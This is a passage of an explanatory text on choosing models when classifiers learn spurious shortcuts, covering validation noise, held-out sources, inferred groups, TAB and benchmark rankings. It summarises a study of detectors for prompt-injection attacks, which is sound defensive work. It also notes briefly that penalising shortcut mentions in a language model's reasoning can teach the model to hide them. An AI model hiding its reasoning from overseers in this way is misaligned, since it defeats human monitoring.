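Searching makes the problem worse, because the winner is often just a lucky candidate. Suppose that 50 candidates are all truly 80% accurate on conflicting examples, that they make independent errors, and that the validation set has 20 conflicting examples. Each candidate has a 1.15% chance (0.8²⁰) of getting all 20 right. The chance that at least one of them does is

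1 − 0.9885⁵⁰ ≈ 44%

On average, the best of the 50 scores about 97%, which is 17 points above its true accuracy.

The noise can also lead to choosing a worse model. If one candidate is truly 90% accurate and the other 49 are 80% accurate, the better one is selected only about 14% of the time with 20 conflicting examples, but more than 90% of the time with 200. Real candidates usually make many of the same mistakes, especially if they are checkpoints from one training run, so the inflation is typically smaller than in this calculation.

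Liu and colleagues tested how small the validation set can be. They tuned JTT for worst-group accuracy on random parts of it and measured worst-group accuracy on the full test set:

| Share of validation set used | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| All | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| 1/5 | 84.0% | 81.1% |
| 1/10 | 86.9% | 81.1% |
| 1/20 | 76.0% | 82.2% |

One twentieth of the Waterbirds validation set is about 60 pictures, of which six or seven would be waterbirds on land. One twentieth of the CelebA validation set contains roughly nine blond men, yet the result was no worse. A few examples can be enough if the candidate models differ a lot, but these are single results, and the CelebA one may be partly luck.

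*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, from April 2026, limited most of its datasets to 800 training and 200 validation pictures, with eight training and two validation pictures in each of the smallest groups. Plain validation accuracy was nearly useless for choosing a model under these conditions. On tissue images from two hospitals, the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy scored 99.0% on the validation set and 55.3% on a balanced test set, where guessing would give 50%.

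For most methods that correct shortcuts, the study selected models by the unweighted mean of the four groups' accuracies. If a group has only two pictures, classifying one of them differently can change that group's accuracy by 50 percentage points and the mean by 12.5.

The results were erratic. In one task, the network had to recognise smiles, and the shortcut was a watermark's opacity. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 4.8% with the true group labels and 40.8% with labels guessed by clustering. Yet only 20% of the pictures that the clustering assigned to one of the small groups belonged there. The study attributes such reversals to the tiny validation groups, which is plausible, though having eight training pictures per group could also make the results unstable.

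Mean accuracy over the groups uses more examples than worst-group accuracy, but selecting on it can favour a change that makes the worst group's accuracy lower. In the study, retraining the last layer of a hair-colour classifier on balanced data raised the mean over groups from 72.7% to 73.1% but lowered worst-group accuracy from 38.2% to 35.8%.

### Holding out a source

If the data come from several hospitals, cameras or datasets, a source left out of training can expose a shortcut that nobody has labelled. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, introduced DomainBed, a set of tests for methods meant to work on new sources, or *domains*. They argue that such a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, and they compare three rules:

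- Training-domain validation holds back some examples from each training source and picks the settings with the best accuracy on them.
- Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation trains a model for each training source, leaving that source out, and averages the accuracies on the sources left out. It then retrains with the best settings on all the training sources.
- Test-domain validation picks the settings with the best accuracy on labelled examples from the new source itself.

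Training-domain validation, like other in-distribution validation, can favour models that rely on shortcuts. Test-domain validation shows what a method could achieve with ideal selection. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allow only one evaluation on the test domain for each combination of settings, after a fixed amount of training, which rules out early stopping. A project that has labelled examples from where the model will be used should select on some of them and keep others for the final test.

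Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, held out whole datasets to test classifiers that detect malicious prompts, such as attempts to make a language model ignore its instructions. Each classifier is a linear model that takes a language model's internal activations as input. The 105,000 prompts come from 18 public datasets, two of which Fomin merged for this test, leaving 17. Six of these contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so a classifier can often label a prompt correctly just by recognising its dataset.

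Fomin compared ordinary cross-validation, in which every dataset contributes to both training and testing, with leaving one dataset out at a time. The scores are AUROCs:

| Language model | Ordinary cross-validation | Whole datasets left out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The classifier built on Llama ranks last of the four in ordinary cross-validation but second on datasets left out of training, where it scores well above both Qwen classifiers. The ordinary scores differ by at most 0.003, so they are almost useless for choosing a model. The scores on left-out datasets differ by up to 0.091, though they may be slightly optimistic because Fomin also used results on those datasets to choose which layer's activations to use.

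It is less clear that shortcuts cause the gap. A linear classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from Llama's activations 89.1% of the time, so the information needed for a shortcut was available. But removing 14 features that looked like dataset-specific shortcuts barely changed the score on left-out datasets, and Fomin does not claim that shortcuts explain the drop. A left-out dataset may also contain a kind of attack missing from the others. Part of the gap could also come from how the score is calculated, since it pools the outputs of 17 separately trained classifiers, which may not use the same scale. Accuracy on individual datasets, which involves no pooling, also fell, by between 1.2 and 25.4 points on the six datasets with official test sets.

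An average over sources can hide a complete failure on one of them. On a dataset of attacks hidden in the output of software tools, the Llama classifier detected 98.9% of the attacks without training on that dataset, while the classifier for the smallest Qwen model detected none. Someone using this rule should therefore check the worst source as well as the average.

Leaving out one source at a time requires many training runs: 850 for 50 combinations of settings and 17 sources. It also cannot detect a shortcut that works in every source, and chest tubes in X-rays of collapsed lungs might be such a shortcut.

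### Worst-class accuracy

When the data come from one source and have no group labels, the simplest alternative to choosing a model by average accuracy is to choose it by accuracy on its worst class. *Change is Hard* found that choosing checkpoints by average accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy on the CheXpert X-rays. Choosing them by worst-class accuracy avoided nearly all of that loss.

The rule helps when the worst group belongs to a rare class, because the group then makes up a larger share of its class than of the whole dataset. Blond men appear in 0.9% of the CelebA training pictures but in about 6% of those that show blond people. Waterbirds on land appear in 1.2% of the Waterbirds training pictures but in 5% of those that show waterbirds.

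Even if one class has a larger share of conflicting examples, that share may be too small to change which model has the higher worst-class accuracy. In the earlier worked example, model A classified 99% of aligned and 40% of conflicting examples correctly, while model B classified 95% and 85% correctly. If 95% of the examples in each class are aligned, the worst-class accuracies are 96.05% for A and 94.5% for B, the same as their average accuracies, so A still scores higher. B scores higher on a class only if more than 8.2% of its examples conflict with the shortcut.

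### Inferred groups

Researchers can divide a validation set into groups without identifying the shortcut, by using a network that already relies on it. The network's errors and outputs help separate examples where the shortcut points to the correct label from those where it points to a wrong one. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2024) uses such groups to choose between models.

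Their method, called EVaLS, starts from a network trained in the ordinary way and retrains only its last layer. It has four steps:

1. Split the validation set at random into a retraining part and a selection part.
2. In each class of the retraining part, take the k examples with the highest loss and the k with the lowest. The high-loss examples are more likely to conflict with the shortcut, so the combined set is more balanced.
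3. Use the original network's outputs to divide each class of the selection part into two groups, looking for a split in which the outputs relate to the labels as differently as possible.
4. Retrain the last layer with several values of k and other settings, and keep the version with the best accuracy in its worst inferred group.

Ghaznavi and colleagues also ran the method with labelled groups in the last step, which isolates the effect of inferring them. The worst-group test accuracies were:

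| Dataset | Ordinary training | EVaLS, inferred groups | EVaLS, labelled groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 66.4% | 88.4% | 89.4% |
| CelebA | 47.4% | 85.3% | 84.6% |
| UrbanCars | 18.7% | 82.1% | 83.5% |

Inferring the groups cost at most 1.4 points, although the results varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points on Waterbirds.

The inferred groups only need to contain different shares of conflicting examples, even if they don't match the real groups. On datasets with shortcuts, the shares in the two halves of a class differed by 28.7 points on average. If conflicting examples make up 30% of one half and 1.3% of the other, model A scores 81.3% in its worse half and model B scores 92%, so the rule correctly picks B.

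If the halves are nearly alike, the rule amounts to choosing by plain accuracy. For the toxic comments in CivilComments, the shares for the rarer class differed by only 0.8 points. If 5.4% of examples conflicted in one half and 4.6% in the other, A would score 95.8% in its worse half and B 94.5%, so the rule would pick A. Ghaznavi and colleagues therefore treat CivilComments and MultiNLI as outside the method's scope. Measuring the difference requires group labels, so someone without them can't tell directly whether the inferred groups are good enough.

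Inferred groups have an advantage when only some of several shortcuts are known. Ghaznavi and colleagues tested this on pictures with a known shortcut, the style of an added image, and an unknown one, its colour. When colour matched the label 95% of the time, retraining the last layer on data balanced only for the known shortcut gave a worst-group accuracy 34.55 points lower than balancing for both. EVaLS did better with inferred groups than with labels for the known shortcut. Incomplete labels can therefore be worse for selection than no labels. Similarly, suppressing one cue in UrbanCars increased some errors from the other.

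One could also infer the groups from other signals, such as the sensitivity to blur that Kumar measured. Any of these signals could produce misleading groups if the unusual examples are mislabelled. The worst inferred group would then consist largely of mislabelled examples, and selecting for accuracy on it would favour models that reproduce the wrong labels.

An expert can take the place of group labels. In one method from the reproducibility study, each picture is edited as little as possible until the classifier changes its answer, and an expert then judges whether the correct answer has changed too. The correct answer changes if the edit turned a frown into a smile, but not if it only darkened a watermark, which would show that the classifier was relying on the watermark. The study kept the checkpoint for which the expert most often agreed with the classifier's new answer.

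This method had the best mean accuracy over groups on six of nine datasets. On images of squares whose background brightness was the shortcut, it raised that mean from 51.1% to 94.5%. On one version of the tissue images it didn't help, and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. The "expert" was a network trained on balanced data, which is more convenient than a real expert. The method also adds some of the edited pictures to the training data, so the results don't show how much the selection rule alone contributed.

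### Avoiding the search

Another approach is to use a method with no settings of its own to choose. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues designed TAB (Targeted Augmentations for Bias mitigation) for this purpose. It works as follows:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way and record the loss of every training example after every pass over the data.
2. Treat each example's losses as a list of numbers, and divide each class into two clusters of examples with similar lists.
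3. Assume that the smaller cluster contains more of the conflicting examples, and repeat randomly chosen examples from it until the two clusters are the same size.
4. Train a new network from scratch on the enlarged dataset.

The full history is useful because conflicting examples often keep a high loss for longer, even if the network eventually fits them. JTT uses the mistakes made after a single number of passes, which someone has to choose. TAB does not have this setting, so it avoids the Price of Unawareness, the worst-group accuracy lost by choosing settings without group labels.

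The table compares TAB with ordinary training. All choices that remained used plain validation accuracy:

| Dataset | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, TAB | Average, ordinary | Average, TAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 44.9% | 55.9% | 97.7% | 97.5% |
| CelebA | 34.8% | 40.0% | 95.5% | 94.7% |
| Coloured digits, odd or even | 56.0% | 81.9% | 85.5% | 95.0% |
| Coloured digits, ten classes | 47.0% | 63.3% | 91.2% | 93.3% |

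On datasets with known shortcuts, TAB beat ordinary training every time and lost less than one point of average accuracy, if any. On a bird dataset with no known shortcut, it lost 1.8 points, while JTT lost 4.9. TAB is therefore a fairly safe choice when nobody knows whether there is a shortcut.

TAB's worst-group accuracies on photographs are still low. Its smaller clusters contained only 41% of the conflicting training pictures in both Waterbirds and CelebA. In the same study, the best settings of Learning from Failure would have reached a worst-group accuracy of about 68% on Waterbirds, 12 points more than TAB. TAB is a reasonable default without group information, but good model selection could achieve more.

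TAB still relies partly on accuracy-based selection. Its learning rate and penalty on large weights were those that gave the best validation accuracy in ordinary training, and the final checkpoint was chosen by early stopping on validation accuracy. Each TAB run took up to 2.5 times as long as ordinary training because TAB trains two networks. However, when the search for settings is included, JTT took 14.8 times as long as TAB on the ten-class digits.

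### Flatness and other properties of the network

If validation data can mislead, we might instead predict how well a network will do from the trained network itself. A popular idea is that networks generalise better if their solution is *flat*, meaning that the training loss rises little when the weights change slightly. Researchers often measure flatness by the largest eigenvalue of the *Hessian*, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. This eigenvalue is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves upward most sharply.

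Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, tested such measures on predictions about molecules, proteins and drug responses. They trained 48 versions of a small network at a time and compared the models they would choose using different scores. They also tested their own score, which requires less computation and is roughly the average squared activation of the network's hidden units.

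Validation loss still ranked the models fairly well on the new molecules, with rank correlations between 0.44 and 0.77. On two protein tasks, the correlations were 0.01 and −0.10, so a substitute for validation would have been most useful there.

On most tasks, the activation score was related to the *generalisation gap*, the difference between a model's loss on the new data and its loss in training. The standard measures of flatness had a weak relation to the gap, or even the opposite of the expected one. Neither kind of score reliably picked better models. On Hydrophobic Core, one of the two protein tasks, the rank correlation between predicted and true values was:

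| Rule for choosing the model | Correlation on new data |
|---|---|
| Lowest validation loss | 0.320 |
| Random choice | 0.312 |
| Lowest activation score | 0.303 |
| Smallest Hessian eigenvalue | 0.229 |

A score can predict the gap and still choose badly, because

loss on new data = training loss + generalisation gap

Choosing the model with the smaller gap can give the worse model. For example, a model with a training loss of 0.1 and a gap of 0.3 has a total loss of 0.4, while a model with a training loss of 0.5 and a gap of 0.05 has a total loss of 0.55.

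The scores can also favour networks that have learned almost nothing. On the other protein task, selecting by the activation score gave a lower mean squared error than selecting by validation loss in all 20 repetitions. But in the typical network selected this way, 99.8% of the hidden units were inactive and the output was nearly the same for every protein. Such a network has a small error if most predictions are bad anyway, but it can't be used to tell which protein is better.

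These experiments used small networks and biological shifts, not known shortcuts. Nagarsekar and colleagues recommend using such measures only as extra diagnostics until one of them chooses models better than validation does. With shortcuts too, a measure that predicts the gap may not identify the best model.

### Predicting accuracy from unlabelled data

Developers often have plenty of unlabelled data from the setting where they will use a model. Several methods estimate a model's accuracy on such data. One finds a confidence threshold on labelled validation data, then takes the share of new examples above that threshold as the estimate. Another uses how often different models agree.

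*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such predictors on 29 datasets and 1,444 trained models, measuring the rank correlation between predicted and true performance across the models for each dataset. For Waterbirds, CelebA and CheXpert, the test set was a single group on which models usually do badly, such as waterbirds on land.

Such a test set is unfair to some predictors. One of them compares the labels that a model predicts with the mix of labels in the validation data. If every test picture shows a waterbird, a perfect model predicts only waterbirds, and this predictor counts the difference as a sign of errors. Its correlation on Waterbirds was −0.96. The last column of the table therefore averages only the five predictors that the researchers also applied to test sets with a single class:

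| Test data | All ten predictors | Five predictors |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 pictures with noise, blur and similar changes | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches) | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| Waterbirds | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| CelebA | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| CheXpert | −0.25 | −0.50 |

The five predictors still did badly on the last three datasets. On individual classes of PACS, they averaged between 0.64 and 0.79, so having a single class doesn't explain their failure. Yu and colleagues attribute it mainly to the shortcuts. A network that has learned to associate blond hair with women can be very confident that a blond man isn't blond, so a method that relies on confidence will predict high accuracy where the network is wrong.

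One predictor, based on the change in average confidence between the validation data and new data, had a correlation of 0.83 on Waterbirds but −0.75 on CheXpert, so a good result on one dataset is no reason to trust it on another.

### How much average accuracy to give up

Selecting for the worst group usually lowers average accuracy. Across the four datasets Liu and colleagues used, JTT raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 points compared with ordinary training, and lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points. Group DRO, which needs group labels for the training data, raised worst-group accuracy by 20.7 points and lowered average accuracy by only 2.8. Part of JTT's drop in average accuracy was therefore due to the method rather than to relying less on the shortcut.

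Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on where people will use the model. The break-even calculation used earlier for models A and B shows how common the worst group must be for the exchange to reduce total errors. On CelebA, JTT gained 33.9 points on blond men and lost about 8 points on everyone else, so it would make fewer errors than ordinary training only if blond men made up more than 19% of the pictures. Group DRO gained 41.7 points and lost about 3.1, so its threshold is 7%. Blond men make up only 0.9% of the dataset.

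If the proportions of the groups stay the same, ordinary training makes the fewest errors on CelebA. Someone might still prefer another model because the proportions could change, mistakes on the rare group do more harm, or it would be unfair for one group to bear most of the errors. These reasons depend on the application, so validation accuracy can't determine which model to choose.

### Why published rankings don't settle the choice

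A developer can't reliably skip most of this work by using the method that did best on a standard benchmark, because the best method differs between benchmarks. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared published results for 22 methods. The best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, a collection of photographs in different settings. Across all the methods, worst-group accuracies on these two benchmarks were negatively correlated.

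One reason is that the benchmarks are difficult for different reasons. Bell and colleagues measure how much of the difficulty comes from the shortcut by training two models, one in the ordinary way and one that gives examples from small groups more weight. Their score is

K = log( P(worst-group labels | reweighted model) / P(worst-group labels | ordinary model) )

A high K means that reweighting makes the correct labels in the worst group much more probable, so the shortcut is a major obstacle. K was 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++. A method that reduces reliance on shortcuts has little to correct on NICO++, where other difficulties matter more.

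Bell and colleagues suggest calculating K for a new dataset and using the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest K. They tested this on eight datasets, treating each in turn as new. Worst-group accuracy was higher on six of the eight than with group DRO, the method with the best average over all the benchmarks, but the average gain over all eight was only 0.35 points.

Always using ReSample, a simple method that balances the training data, did about half a point better still. Most of that advantage came from MetaShift, where the method chosen using the closest benchmark scored 72.3% instead of 80.0%. Calculating K also requires group labels, and someone who has those can compare the methods directly on their own data. Published results are more useful for deciding which methods to include in that comparison. Group DRO and simple reweighting or resampling are good candidates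 because they did fairly well on many benchmarks.

### A short procedure

The following steps suit a project that can collect at least some examples on which a suspected shortcut fails.

1. Name the suspects. Before training, list the features that could predict the label without being part of the task, such as the source of the data, the background, marks on an image or the length of an answer. Add any that turn up in blind tests or in the errors of a first model.
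2. Build a test set that breaks them. Collect or create examples on which each suspect points to the wrong label, and some on which several do so together. A random sample is an inefficient source. If a group makes up 1.2% of the data, finding 200 examples means checking about 16,700. Searching for them deliberately or editing existing examples is usually faster. Use one half of the set for selection and put the other half aside.
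3. Fix the rule before searching. For example, choose the highest worst-group accuracy among candidates with an average accuracy of at least 92%, and treat differences smaller than the standard error as ties. Weight the groups by their expected shares when calculating the average. Include ordinary training and simple rebalancing among the candidates. For language models, score the behaviour itself and not how rarely the written reasoning mentions a shortcut, since a penalty can teach a model to hide it.
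4. Keep the final test unseen. The winner's validation score is probably too high, as the example with 50 equal candidates shows. Test the chosen model once on the half that was set aside. If the result is poor and the search continues, the next final test needs new examples.
5. Report both accuracies. Give the average with the group weights used, and the worst-group accuracy with the number of examples in that group. Also state the selection rule and how many candidates it compared, because a worst-group accuracy of 90% means much less if it is the best of 50 scores on 20 examples than if it comes from one test on 500.
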